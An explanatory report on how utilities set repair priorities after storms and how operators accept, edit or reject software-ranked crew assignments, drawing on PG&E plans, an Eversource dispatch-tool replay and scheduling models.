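# Human Review of Software-Suggested Repair Priorities in Infrastructure Recovery

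## How repairs are ordered after a network failure, and what the operator decides

When a storm, an earthquake or an equipment failure breaks a power, water or road network in many places at once, the owner has more damage than its crews can repair at the same time, so someone has to decide the order of repairs. The place of a damaged component or outage in that order is its repair priority. Utilities have traditionally set priorities using a written list and the experience of their staff. Software can now calculate a ranking, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop" when a suggestion takes effect only after a person approves it.

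The operator is the person in a control room or storm centre who decides where to send each crew and which switching actions to take. Large utilities split the role among several people. Most of the evidence on how operators handle software rankings comes from electricity networks, so this section follows one power outage from the first report to the last.

### From the first report to restored service

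PG&E's *Electric Annex to the CERP*, the 2024 edition of the electric emergency plan of Pacific Gas and Electric in California, sets out the sequence in detail. As a plan, it shows who should decide at each step. What people do in practice may differ, and corrective notes in the plan describe two occasions when it did.

When a tree falls on a power line, the utility receives reports from customers by phone and online, from 911 centres, from smart meters, and from SCADA, the remote link through which a control room monitors and operates equipment. The reports go into the outage management system (OMS), the utility's software record of outages, affected customers and crew assignments. The OMS uses the pattern of reports to estimate where the fault lies, as *Repair and Resource Scheduling in Unbalanced Distribution Systems using Neighborhood Search* (Arif, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes.

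A distribution operator in the control centre first decides which switches to open and close so that power reaches as many customers as possible by another route. The operator works the switches remotely or directs field staff to do it by hand. Duquesne Light, the utility that serves Pittsburgh, reports in *2026/2027 Storm Response and 2026 Summer Readiness* (2026) that automatic devices divide each of its main circuits into blocks of roughly 250 to 600 customers, and that operators can usually isolate a fault and restore everyone downstream of it within five minutes. Some PG&E circuits have FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration), software that reroutes power automatically. Switching reduces the outage to the customers who have no other route, and they must wait for a crew to make repairs.

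The next step is damage assessment, a field inspection to find what is broken. A PG&E dispatcher sends a troubleshooter, a qualified electrical worker who usually works alone. The troubleshooter makes the site safe, finds the cause and attempts the repair if it will take less than about an hour. In a big storm there are too few troubleshooters, so the utility adds assessors in ones and twos or sends whole teams to patrol the damaged area. A utility presentation included in handouts from the University of Rochester Medical Center (2025) allows 24 hours from the start of restoration for a preliminary survey of broken poles, downed wires and blocked roads, and 48 hours for a detailed one. Any ranking of repairs made in the first day or two is therefore based partly on guesses about the damage.

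Staff compile the assessor's findings into a job package with a map, a material list, photographs, and an estimator's drawing if a pole or transformer needs sizing. At PG&E, the lead of the local storm room, or a work assignment desk in larger events, checks and signs the package, sets its priority and picks the crew. A software ranking of repairs would enter at this step. It would have to account for jobs that depend on one another. Arif and colleagues note that tree crews have to clear a site before line crews can work there. The power to a downed line also has to be off before anyone can repair it.

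When a repair is complete, a clerk updates the OMS after hearing from the crew, or the crew updates it from the field. In *System Operator Identifies, Locates, Isolates and Restores Service after a Fault*, a use case from the US government's smart-grid programme, the system operator then uses the restoration software to return the repaired section to service. Confirming that repairs are complete matters for safety as well as record-keeping. In February 2017, during storm work in Watsonville, a PG&E crew finished its repair and energised a side line to test it, unaware that repairs at a second location on the same line were incomplete. The operator could not see accurate locations for the trouble or the crews. PG&E classed the event as having the potential for serious injury or death.

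The size of the storm also affects who decides, from a dispatcher choosing between individual outages to a commander choosing between counties. On an ordinary day, PG&E's central dispatchers assign outages one by one. When the volume overwhelms them, they can hand assessment work to divisional emergency centres, which may assign crews to whole circuits or areas rather than single orders. PG&E's top emergency level covers events with more than 2,080 sustained outages, against 560 repair crews, or nearly four outages per crew. A review of the 2022 winter storms found that decisions about resources appeared to come from the top down, without relying on local centres to identify what they needed.

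### What is on the screen and what comes by phone

Engineers at the utility Eversource built a tool for sending out damage-assessment crews. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (Shah, Tajmajer and colleagues, 2025) describes what the dispatcher works with. Each outage appears as a ticket with a location and a few attributes, and each crew has a status: available, assigned, en route, on site or cleared. Without the tool, the operator scans the queue, weighs urgency against local geography, picks a crew, gives it one assignment and waits for the next update. In a heavy storm, decisions made minutes apart can conflict, or send a crew back through territory it has already covered.

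The tool scores each ticket's priority on three attributes, in strict order: whether it involves a priority customer or critical location, how many customers it affects, and how old it is. The tool then weighs that score against the distance by road. The score leaves out much of what matters in a storm, and the operator is often the first to hear that information.

A distance table calculated on open roads will rank a job as near even when fallen trees or police cordons block the way. After a May tornado in Granite City, Illinois, a supervisor at the utility Ameren told the trade magazine *T&D World* that fallen trees, some of them in the road, made it extremely difficult for crews to reach the poles and lines (*Power Restoration in the Face of Nature's Fury*). The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) treats working with law enforcement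 on access to damaged sites as critical.

According to PG&E, the first notice of a hazard often comes through a 911 centre, when police or firefighters are already guarding the site. The call goes to PG&E's gas dispatch desk, which takes all such calls from public agencies. Staff there type the report into the outage system and pass it to electric dispatch, so for some minutes after the call the hazard does not appear in the system.

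The OMS already flags a hospital as critical, so the hospital's score is the same whether its backup generator is running well or has an hour of fuel left. PG&E's emergency centres have a staff position to liaise with critical customers, and a separate department can bring a temporary generator, which might let the line repair wait. An operator who has just learned that a hospital's generator is failing has a good reason to depart from the ranking, but the record may never show that reason. Operators do not always learn of problems first, though, because smart meters and SCADA can register an outage before anyone phones.

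### The usual order and its gaps

Duquesne Light calls its order of priorities "generally universal" in the industry. Crews first deal with hazards to the public, such as wires across a highway or burning equipment. They then restore facilities that provide critical services: hospitals, police and fire stations, water and sanitary authorities, and nursing homes. Next they repair the major circuits that bring back the most customers, then small neighbourhoods, and finally the wires to single houses.

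Other published lists differ more than that phrase suggests. Once downed lines are de-energized, the Department of Energy's *Restoration Process Step by Step* (2018) puts power plants, transmission lines and substations before hospitals. FirstEnergy's *Service Restoration Process* also puts high-voltage lines before hospitals, but says the order may change with specific conditions. The lists differ mostly for physical reasons, since even though a hospital is the most important customer, crews cannot restore its grid power until the substation that feeds it is working.

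Even an agreed list doesn't rank jobs within a class, so it cannot settle which of two nursing homes gets the only available crew. Its aims also conflict. Restorations are commonly measured by customer-hours lost, the number of customers without service multiplied by the hours each waits. Suppose one crew has two jobs, a main circuit serving 900 customers that needs six hours and a side line serving 100 that needs half an hour. Repairing the main circuit first, as the list requires, results in 6,050 customer-hours lost, compared with 5,900 if the crew starts with the side line. The saving is small and depends entirely on the repair estimates, which may be inaccurate.

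Fairness also complicates the order of repairs. PG&E's emergency centres have to balance restoring the most customers in the least time against restoring small groups who have been out for long, and they aim to address every customer within 24 hours. The plan leaves it to leadership's judgment when to send a dedicated crew to a single house that has waited two days. After a catastrophe, PG&E may divide its resources in advance: 60% for the largest or longest outages, 30% for priority customers and 10% for unusual problems that a priority list wouldn't cover. The Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, warned in a 1995 order that "rigid adherence to restoration priorities may impede" a utility's effort to restore its whole system.

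### How much the software may do by itself

The approval mode determines whether software only informs the operator, proposes an action and waits for approval, or acts by itself. PG&E's planning after an earthquake is an example of the first. An automated report estimates the damage within 15 minutes, and managers use it to decide where to send assessors.

Grid software offers the other two modes as explicit settings. In Oracle's version of FLISR, a utility chooses a mode for each feeder, the line that carries power out from a substation. In disabled mode, the software does not run on that feeder, for instance because the data are not good enough. In manual mode, it produces solutions that an operator has to review, and Oracle recommends this mode for building confidence. In automatic mode, it carries out the best solution it finds. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* also describes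 a restore-only setting, in which a feeder can help restore its neighbours but its own faults are not handled automatically.

In the manual mode described in Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, the operator inspects the solutions and accepts the default or adjusts it. The operator then has the software generate a switching plan and reviews it. After that, the operator can work through the steps one at a time or give a single approval for the software to execute them all.

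Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, propose a different division of control: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI control with a human fallback. They also describe GridOptions, a tool in a transmission company's control room that shows operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operator compares these plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The paper presents a design framework and did not test whether operators make better choices when they can compare plans.

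The middle mode applies to repair crews, because a person approves the assignment in both PG&E's plan and Eversource's tool. An operator can respond to a suggestion in five ways.

| Response | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The suggestion becomes the crew's instruction | The top job is a main circuit, the road is open, and the crew goes |
| Edit | The operator changes the crew or the order and keeps the rest | Two crews swap jobs because only one carries the right transformer |
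| Lock | A crew stays paired with a job when the software recalculates | The crew that knows a hospital's equipment stays on it |
| Defer | The job waits until a fact comes in | Police expect to reopen a flooded road at noon |
| Reject | The operator turns the suggestion down | The "power line" in the top ticket is a telephone cable |

Editing and rejecting are overrides, but deferring is not. Shah and colleagues' tool has no defer command, but the operator can freeze a crew, or a first task that the operator has already published, to exclude it from the next calculation. If a log records only acceptances and rejections, an operator who waits an hour for a road report will either be recorded as disagreeing with the software or not be recorded at all.

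### Relying on the software too much, too little, or about right

An operator shows automation bias when reliance on the software leads them to follow a wrong suggestion or miss a problem it did not flag. For example, an operator might send a crew to a main circuit because the software ranks it first, even though a troubleshooter has just radioed that the circuit is live and only a side line is down. An operator might also miss a wire lying across a school path because it has no ticket and they work down the list without asking whether it is complete.

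Algorithm aversion is the rejection of software advice that is better than one's own judgment, often after seeing the software make a mistake. For example, the tool sends a crew to a flooded road in the morning, so the operator ignores its ranking that afternoon and assigns jobs using only their own judgment. The crews then cross the same district repeatedly, driving more than they would have if the operator had followed the ranking.

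Appropriate reliance means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The same operator would reject the flooded job, accept the next four, and check the 911 log for hazards that have no ticket yet.

Operators who judge suggestions well are hard to distinguish by acceptance rate from those who judge them badly. If a storm produces 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, an operator who accepts exactly those 90 has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who accepts all ten wrong suggestions and 80 of the right ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which suggestions were right, and after a real storm nobody can observe how a different repair order would have turned out.

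### How common the software is

The best recent figures for the United States come from an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which one executive from each of 60 investor-owned electric utilities answered for the company. Every company was piloting or deploying traditional AI, which includes predictive models and optimisation, and 38% were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. The three most widely deployed uses were outage management, asset inspection and equipment condition monitoring. In infrastructure maintenance, the category with the highest deployment overall, between 35% and 52% of companies had deployed each use, so even the leading applications have probably reached only about half of the companies.

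These numbers should be read with some care, partly because one of the survey's authors leads Deloitte's commercial geospatial business in the United States and the survey is about geospatial intelligence and AI. The sample does not include municipal or cooperative utilities. "Outage management" is also a broad label that can cover sorting customer reports or routing crews, and a company may sort reports without ranking repairs. The survey did not measure how often operators accept what the software proposes.

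### Water, roads and telecoms

Other networks are also short of repair crews, but they differ physically in ways that affect the order of repairs. A water utility can close valves to isolate a burst main, but the pipe is underground, so finding the damage may take digging, and the water may need testing before people can drink it. Road users do much of the rerouting themselves. Roads have no meters to count who has lost service, and the first road to clear may be the one that other repair crews need. Telecoms sites often run on batteries for some hours after the power fails, so their repair priority can depend on the remaining battery time, which is unrelated to damage.

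The networks also depend on one another. PG&E counts critical pumping stations, sewage plants and communication centres among the customers it considers for early restoration, so a power operator's ranking partly determines when water and telephone services return. In their literature review, *Deciding Infrastructure Reconstruction Priorities After Disasters*, Madariaga, Farnsworth and colleagues find many models for setting priorities across connected systems, but suspect a gap between those models and what people do after a disaster.

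## Models of repair order and of what human review can add

A model of repair order represents storm damage as a list of jobs and searches for the sequence that results in the least harm. The research consists of mathematical proofs and computer simulations, mostly about electricity networks, and involves no operators. It can be used to estimate how much a correction to the ranking would reduce harm and how much harm the delay for checking would add, but not how often operators make good corrections.

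### The scheduling problem and the sorting rule

In the basic problem, each job has a repair time and a number of customers who get their power back when the crew finishes. A job can also carry a weight, so that a hospital counts for more than one customer. The aim is to minimize the weighted customer-hours lost, counted from the start of the restoration. Fuller versions add driving time between sites and dependencies in the network.

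In 1956, W. E. Smith published an exact solution for one crew with no driving and no dependencies between jobs. The crew minimises the total time customers wait by taking jobs in descending order of customers divided by repair hours. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues, 2020) proves the rule by comparing two neighbouring jobs in a sequence, with customer numbers w₁ and w₂ and repair times p₁ and p₂. If job 1 goes first, the customers on job 2 wait p₁ hours longer, which adds w₂ × p₁ customer-hours to the total. If job 2 goes first, the added wait is w₁ × p₂. Every other job finishes at the same time either way, so job 1 should go first when w₁ × p₂ is larger than w₂ × p₁, or equivalently when w₁/p₁ is larger than w₂/p₂. Any sequence that breaks the rule contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total, so only a sorted sequence can be the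 best one.

Lawler and colleagues add that interrupting a job never helps in this problem. That result holds only if the crew knows all the jobs and repair times at the start, which it seldom does after a storm.

Some utilities already follow something like Smith's rule. *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) compares two published policies. FirstEnergy sends crews first to the outages with the most customers, regardless of repair time. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned utilities, describes crews repairing the lines that return service to the most customers in the least time, which is close to Smith's ratio. The two policies can produce different repair orders when the outage with the most customers is also slow to repair.

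### What makes a real storm harder

A utility with several crews has to assign jobs to crews as well as order the jobs. *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) restates the standard result that in the best schedule, each crew's own list still follows the ratio rule. But working down a single sorted list can divide the jobs badly. Suppose two crews face two side lines, each with 101 customers and an hour's work, and a circuit with 200 customers and two hours' work. The side lines have a slightly higher ratio of customers to hours, so under the rule each crew takes one, and nobody starts on the circuit for an hour. The outages then total 802 customer-hours. If one crew goes straight to the circuit while the other repairs both side lines, the total is 703.

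The damage from this effect is limited when the repair times are accurate. Giving the next job on the sorted list to whichever crew is free then produces a schedule at most about 21% worse than the best possible one, a classical result that *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) takes as its starting point. Tan and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule for several crews is NP-hard, which means that no known method will solve every large case in a practical amount of time.

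Dependencies can make the simple ratio badly misleading. Suppose a broken line serves no customers directly and needs an hour's work, and a second broken line beyond it serves 900 customers and needs two hours. The first line has a ratio of zero and would go to the bottom of the list, although those customers cannot get power without it. Tan and colleagues instead score a line together with damaged lines that depend on it. They divide the group's combined customers by its combined repair time, and use the highest value from any such group. Here the first line scores 300 customers an hour. Following these scores gives the best possible order for one crew. For several crews it gives an approximation, with total harm always less than twice the minimum.

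In simulations the approximation did well. On a test network of 123 nodes it produced a schedule in less than a second, while an exact optimisation program, stopped after an hour, had found one about 35% worse. On a much larger network with ten crews, Tan and colleagues found that their method had restored roughly 10% more of the network by the halfway point than either published utility policy, though all three finished at about the same time. This comparison was a single simulated case in which every line was broken, the weights were mostly random, and crew travel was left out.

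That last simplification is common. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes, 2024) separates scheduling models, which usually leave out travel and treat all crews as identical, from routing models, which include travel. When travel is included, the time a job takes depends on where the crew was before.

The utility may also know which places have lost power without knowing which of them have a fault. Biswas, Çavdar and Geunes (2025), in *Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information*, simulated one crew working without that knowledge. A visit could be wasted, but each repair revealed something about the lines beyond it. They trained a routing policy on simulated storms and compared it with two simple rules: going first to the location with the most others depending on it, and going to the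 nearest location.

The results depended on how much of the crew's time went on driving. On one network of 20 locations, with long repairs and a 25% chance of a fault at each uncertain location, visiting locations by priority alone gave a total outage time only about 7% above the trained policy's. When repairs took no time and the chance of a fault was 90%, it gave more than twice the trained policy's total. Going to the nearest location gave 2.9 times the trained policy's total in the first case and twice the total in the second. So a ranking that ignores roads may be nearly right after an ice storm that snaps poles, but poor after a windstorm that leaves many quick jobs far apart. Training the policy took up to 57 hours for networks of this size, although a utility could do this before a storm.

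Ayalon and Cohen worked out exactly how bad the sorted order can become when repair time estimates are wrong. They multiply the largest factor of overestimation by the largest factor of underestimation, and for one crew the sorted order can be worse than the best order by a factor of up to the square root of that product. If some jobs take twice as long as expected and others half as long, the product is four, and the sorted order can be up to twice as bad as the best order. They also prove that no other fixed procedure using the same estimates can guarantee a better result, unless crews may stop jobs partway through. A utility that wants to do better needs better estimates, which someone at the pole can supply by phone.

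### A worked example with two overrides

Suppose one crew has three jobs, with no driving and no dependencies between them.

| Job | Customers | Repair time | Customers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 6 hours | 200 |
| B | 500 | 2 hours | 250 |
| C | 90, including a hospital | 1 hour | 90 |

The software sorts by the last column and proposes B, A, C. The customers on B wait 2 hours, those on A wait 8, and those on C wait 9, for a total of 1,000 + 9,600 + 810 = 11,410 customer-hours. If every customer counts the same, no other order gives a lower total. Repairing the largest outage first would bring the total to 12,010.

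An operator worried about the hospital might move C to the top. The order C, B, A costs 12,390 customer-hours, 980 more than the software's order, but the hospital gets its power back after one hour instead of nine. If every customer counts equally, this override is a mistake. It becomes the best order only if the utility counts C as at least 250 customers, the point at which C's ratio matches B's. The line has 89 other customers, so the hospital would have to count as at least 161.

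If C counts as between 200 and 250 customers, the best order is a compromise, B, C, A, which restores the hospital after three hours. An operator who thinks the hospital matters more than one house but less than 161 houses may do better by moving it up one place than by putting it first.

Suppose instead that the hospital is not a concern, but a troubleshooter radios in that A will take three hours instead of six, which doubles A's ratio to 400. The order A, B, C comes to 3,600 + 2,500 + 540 = 6,640 customer-hours, while the software's order would come to 7,540, so this override saves 900. The operator doesn't need a precise estimate, because A should go first if it takes less than 4.8 hours.

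An operator who moves C up is making a value judgment, while one who moves A up is correcting a factual error. When the utility later reviews these decisions, it can check the crew's times to see whether A took three hours, but no field record will show whether a hospital should count as 161 customers. A log that records both changes simply as overrides hides this difference from the reviewers.

The remedies differ too. If the operator enters three hours as the new repair time and lets the software recalculate, the correction improves every later suggestion, which dragging A to the top of the list would not do. If operators keep moving hospitals up, the software's weight for hospitals is probably wrong, and the utility should either change it or explain to the operators why it won't.

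### What the review costs

When a crew needs approval before it can start, the time the operator spends on review adds to the customers' wait. In the example, all 1,790 customers are without power at the start. If the crew stands idle for 10 minutes while the operator checks the ranking, everyone waits 10 minutes longer, which adds about 298 customer-hours to the outage.

Finding the mistake about A saves 900. The review therefore pays only if it finds an error of that size about one time in three. More generally, holding the crews is worthwhile when

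customers waiting × length of the hold < chance of finding an error × customer-hours saved by correcting it.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same kind of condition for people who check what software has read from financial documents. Review has the lower expected cost if

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the chance that the software is right, r is the chance that an error remains after the review, c is the cost of reviewing and L is the loss from an error. With c = 298, L = 900 and a perfect reviewer, the software has to be right less than about 67% of the time. The formula also shows when review is hopeless. Once the hold in the example lasts longer than about half an hour, it costs more than the 900 customer-hours at stake, and no ranking is bad enough to justify it.

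The one-in-three figure assumes an operator who notices every error, always corrects it properly and never spoils a ranking that was right. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in NASA's archive, sets out a fuller comparison that includes the chances of a missed failure and a false alarm. In the repair example, a false alarm would be an operator hearing that A is a three-hour job when it really takes six and sending the crew there first, which would lose 600 customer-hours. Suppose the operator catches 80% of the real errors and raises a false alarm over 10% of the correct rankings. The software then has to be wrong about 46% of the time for a 10-minute hold to save as many customer-hours as it loses. The 80%, the 10% and the 10 minutes are invented for illustration. A utility would need its own records of approval delays and of how corrections turned out.

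Most of the customer-hours lost to review come from the crew sitting idle, which the utility can avoid. If the crew sets off for B at once while the operator checks the ranking, the check adds no outage time when the ranking is correct. If the operator finds after 10 minutes that A should have come first, the crew turns round. The lost 10 minutes add 298 customer-hours of outage, but the correction saves 900, for a net saving of 602. Turning round remains worthwhile until the crew has lost about half an hour. The operator can review the order of A and C during the two hours the crew spends on B without delaying anyone.

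This is also a case where interrupting a job helps, because the operator has learned something nobody knew at the start. But a crew with a pole half out of the ground can't simply drive away, so the operator's best chance to change the first job is before work begins.

In a larger storm, it matters a great deal which crews wait. If 100 crews each had a separate list like the one in the example, holding all of them for 10 minutes would add about 29,800 customer-hours of outage. If the operator could check only five lists in that time, even correcting a 900-customer-hour error in each would save only 4,500 customer-hours. Holding just the crews assigned to those five lists would add about 1,490.

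The operator's attention is also limited. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts while other tasks wait. Each extra unit of checking removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, so the first minutes reduce risk the most, and a draft should be reviewed only when its risk is above a threshold. That threshold depends on how much an extra minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. This suggests that a storm-room operator should check nearly every suggestion on a quiet night but, in a big storm, concentrate on those there is a particular reason to doubt, such as one based on a repair time that nobody in the field has confirmed.

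These calculations do not account for safety, because customer-hours measure how long customers wait and not the risk that someone energises a line while a crew is still working on it. An operator who needs 10 minutes to find out where the crews are should take that time, whatever the break-even calculation shows.

### Who should set the weights

The hospital override works only if somebody has decided how much weight to give a hospital. Tan and colleagues leave that decision to the utility and assume the weights are already set. The Eversource priority score, by contrast, ranks by critical status before customer numbers, so before distance is considered, C would outrank A however many customers A had.

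Giving every customer a weight of one is also a choice. It tends to delay repairs in thinly populated areas, because a rural line may need as much work as an urban one and serve a tenth of the people. It also counts ten customers who each wait an hour the same as one who waits ten hours. Tan and colleagues write that the economic and social costs of an outage rise exponentially with its length, yet their measure of harm grows linearly. If the harm to each customer grew with the square of the wait instead, the best order in the example would become A, B, C, even with A at six hours.

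Giving a hospital's power line a high weight also achieves little if the hospital has no water, and a power company's software may have no record of the water main. *Decision support for prioritizing critical societal services* (2025) models power, water and road repairs together, and tests the method on a synthetic network with two hospitals. In the test, cooperation between the networks affected how soon the hospitals' services came back, as well as how soon each utility's did.

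There is a good case for fixing the weights before the storm, and for having them set by people who answer to the public, such as a regulator or the utility's senior managers after a consultation. The same hospital would then get the same weight on every shift, and residents of the district that waits longest could see why. One objection is that a hospital's urgency depends on the state of its generator, which nobody can know in advance. A utility could meet much of this objection by deciding beforehand how the weight should vary with the generator's remaining fuel, and letting the operator enter the fuel level. The operator would then only have to supply a fact, and would not have to decide alone during a storm how to weigh a hospital against households.

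Surveys could also give residents a say, but they are slow and few people answer them. *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures* (Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model in place of the residents. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 invent 200 people, each with attributes such as age, occupation and experience of disasters. In the scenario, a tornado had damaged nine water and power services in three communities, and the prompt included a social vulnerability score for each community. The model answered as each person in turn, choosing between two repairs at a time. Nine repairs make 36 pairs, so the model gave 7,200 answers, which the researchers combined into a single ranking.

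The simulated residents ranked water for a school in the most vulnerable community first and water for a commercial area last. The researchers had expected them to favour their own community when the prompt named it, but the ranking was the same with and without that information. The researchers suspect that the vulnerability score outweighed everything else, though the simulated residents could also have been fair-minded. Real residents might well favour their own community more.

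The researchers then repeated the exercise with six variations of the prompt. Agreement with the original ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation), ranged from 0.39 to 0.72. It was lowest when they asked for the explanation in different words, which reversed the order of 11 of the 36 pairs. Restoring power to homes in the most vulnerable community ranked eighth when the researchers reworded the question, and first when the model had to choose before giving its reasons.

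Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya and colleagues conclude that the top priorities were stable and that the lower ranks moved more. This fairly describes the top five as a group, but the original first choice stayed first in only four of the six variants. That matters when only one crew is free, because the only decision then is which repair to start first.

They acknowledge that the fairness in their results reflects the values in their prompts, and present the work as a proof of concept that they plan to test with real surveys. A newer model might give steadier answers, but that would not show that residents agreed with them. For now, a utility that took its weights from the model's answers would leave much of the decision to whoever wrote the prompt. The method may be more useful for drafting the questions in a real consultation, since it is a cheap way to find out which wordings change the answer.

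## Storm replays and simulations of software-set repair order

In a storm replay, researchers take the records of a real storm, let software assign the crews, and compare its assignments with those the operators made. In a simulation, researchers invent the storm, so they also have to decide what the operators would have done. Both methods can show how much a software ranking might improve on customary practice. Neither includes an operator who accepts, edits or rejects the software's suggestions, so the results don't measure the effect of human review.

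### How the Eversource tool assigns crews

The most useful replay concerns Eversource's tool for damage-assessment crews. These crews inspect damage rather than repair it, but the operator makes much the same decision about which crew goes to which ticket next. *Optimized Rolling Allocation of Outages for Damage Assesment* (Shah, Tajmajer and Ntakou, 2025) describes the tool, which Eversource has used during live storms in Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire.

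A cycle starts at a fixed interval, or when a crew needs more work and the operator agrees to a run. The tool reads the open tickets, the status of each crew and the operator's standing instructions from the OMS. It has no live GPS, so it assumes that each crew is at the last site it confirmed. It then scores every pairing of a crew with a ticket:

score = priority of the ticket − β × travel time

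The number β is how many customers the utility will pass over to save a minute of driving. If β is 2, a ticket with 60 customers that is 10 minutes away scores 40, and one with 80 customers that is 25 minutes away scores 30, so the crew should go to the smaller outage. Reports from police and fire services always come first, regardless of score.

The tool assigns all available crews to tickets in one calculation to maximize the total score. This can give a different result from choosing for each crew in turn. Suppose crew 1 is 10 minutes from ticket A and 15 from ticket B, while crew 2 is 12 minutes from A and 40 from B. An operator who assigns crew 1 first will naturally send it to A, leaving crew 2 to drive 40 minutes to B, for a total of 50 minutes. Sending crew 1 to B and crew 2 to A takes a total of 27 minutes. Both tickets get a crew either way, so their priorities don't affect the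 choice.

The tool then treats each crew as if it had arrived at its new ticket, removes the assigned tickets from the list and matches again. It repeats this once more, so each crew ends up with three tasks in order. Because each round considers only the next task, the first round can leave a crew badly placed for the second. Shah and colleagues argue that the result is still close to the best plan because conditions change slowly between runs, but they do not test it against a plan that optimises all three tasks together.

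The operator sees three tasks for each crew, with a short reason for each, and can edit them before publishing. On approval, the tool writes the plan to the OMS and freezes each crew's first task so that a later run cannot redirect the crew while it is driving. The second and third tasks can still change. If the operator takes too long, the tool prompts them to review the plan again, because the tickets and the crews' positions will have changed.

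The operator can also freeze a whole crew, for instance one that has lost radio contact, or lock a crew to a ticket and let the tool plan the other crews' work around that assignment. Both are hard constraints, so the tool must obey them however much they lower the total score. This keeps the operator's knowledge in the plan when the tool recalculates, but it also keeps any mistakes, and the tool will keep planning around a bad lock until someone removes it.

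Planning three tasks per crew is a compromise between computing time and interruptions. With seven crews, a run took 25 seconds for one task per crew, 45 seconds for three and two minutes for five. Planning one task at a time would require the operator to return to the screen nearly every time a crew finished, while operators told the engineers that waiting several minutes was unacceptable in a storm. Planning three tasks also lets crews keep working while the operator reviews the next plan. A crew becomes eligible for new work when it has one task left, so a prompt review need not delay any crew.

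Planning all the assessment crews together may also give each person more to check. Eversource staffs each local work centre with at least two people to assign these crews, and Shah and colleagues suggest that with joint planning only one is needed. A single coordinator with seven crews would have up to 21 assignments to check in each run, although approval fixes only the first seven.

### Replaying the storm of 7 March 2025

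For the replay, the engineers ran the tool on the OMS records of a storm in New Hampshire on 7 March 2025. They gave it the same crews and tickets that the operators had, and each run could use only the tickets that had already come in. This restriction is important because a tool with data on later outages could easily outperform operators working without it.

The replay covers seven crews and 90 outages at one work centre, Keene, between noon and six o'clock. The crews' historical routes totalled 762 miles and the tool's totalled 365, which is 397 miles, or 52%, shorter. At the 20 to 25 miles an hour that Shah and colleagues give as a typical speed in a storm, the difference is 16 to 20 hours of driving, or between two and three hours per crew.

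Shah and colleagues describe manual dispatch as assigning each crew the ticket that looks closest, yet the operators' routes were more than twice as long as the tool's. Inefficiency probably explains part of the gap. Several people were assigning crews in the same area, none of them could plan for all the crews, and the maps show routes crossing repeatedly. But operators may also have passed over the nearest ticket because a road was closed, a hospital needed attention, or a crew was near the end of its shift. The OMS records where the crews went, but dividing the 397 miles between the two explanations would require knowing the operators' reasons.

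The tool is meant to shorten the drives and get crews to important tickets early, so Shah and colleagues also counted the customers on the first three tickets each crew assessed.

| Crew | Miles, operators | Miles, tool | Customers on first three tickets, operators | Customers on first three tickets, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 77 | 12 | 45 |
| 2 | 115 | 60 | 19 | 36 |
| 3 | 75 | 73 | 62 | 65 |
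| 4 | 114 | 49 | 19 | 35 |
| 5 | 223 | 34 | 37 | 44 |
| 6 | 70 | 46 | 19 | 3 |
| 7 | 39 | 26 | 12 | 20 |
| All | 762 | 365 | 180 | 248 |

The tool's early tickets covered 38% more customers, though the numbers are small and crew 1 accounts for nearly half of the difference. Crew 6 did much worse under the tool. The mileage savings are also uneven. Crew 5 accounts for 189 of the 397 miles saved, and without it the reduction falls from 52% to 39%. That crew's historical route of 223 miles may be wrong, because it would take nearly nine hours at 25 miles an hour and the replay covers only six. Because both comparisons are with the operators' own decisions, they do not show how much of the improvement would have come from a simpler rule, such as sending each crew to the closest open ticket, which an operator could check at a glance on a map.

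### What the replay cannot settle

The crews in the replay never met a fallen tree that was missing from the map or a gate that nobody could open. The operators' crews worked in the real storm, where anything that went wrong affected the order in which they reached their tickets. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the operators, and the mileage doesn't show how unfair it is. The replay also covers only six hours of one storm at one work centre. In a storm that closed half the roads, the operators' local knowledge would presumably matter more, but so would the difficulty of keeping track of dozens of crews.

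The replay also did not measure when anyone's power came back. Assessment comes before repair, and a customer whose broken pole is inspected early may still wait a day for a line crew. The paper sometimes calls customers "restored" when their tickets had only been assessed. Shah and colleagues expect earlier assessment of large outages to reduce the total time that customers spend without power, which is plausible but depends on repair crews being free to act on the reports. The replay kept the historical times when crews became available, so it cannot show how much sooner the shorter drives would have freed them.

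The main gap on human review is that the engineers assumed the operator would publish every plan unchanged. The live tool logs each OMS snapshot, the solution it produced and any edits the operator made, but Shah and colleagues do not report how often operators accepted, edited or rejected the suggestions. The 397 miles are therefore an estimate of what the tool would have saved if everyone had followed its suggestions and nothing had interfered.

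### Simulated gains over customary practice

Simulations can cover hundreds of storms, rather than the single storm in a replay, but the researchers have to supply the human repair order that they compare with the software's. They usually write a rule meant to represent current practice and apply it mechanically, as Tan and colleagues did with the published policies of FirstEnergy and the Edison Electric Institute.

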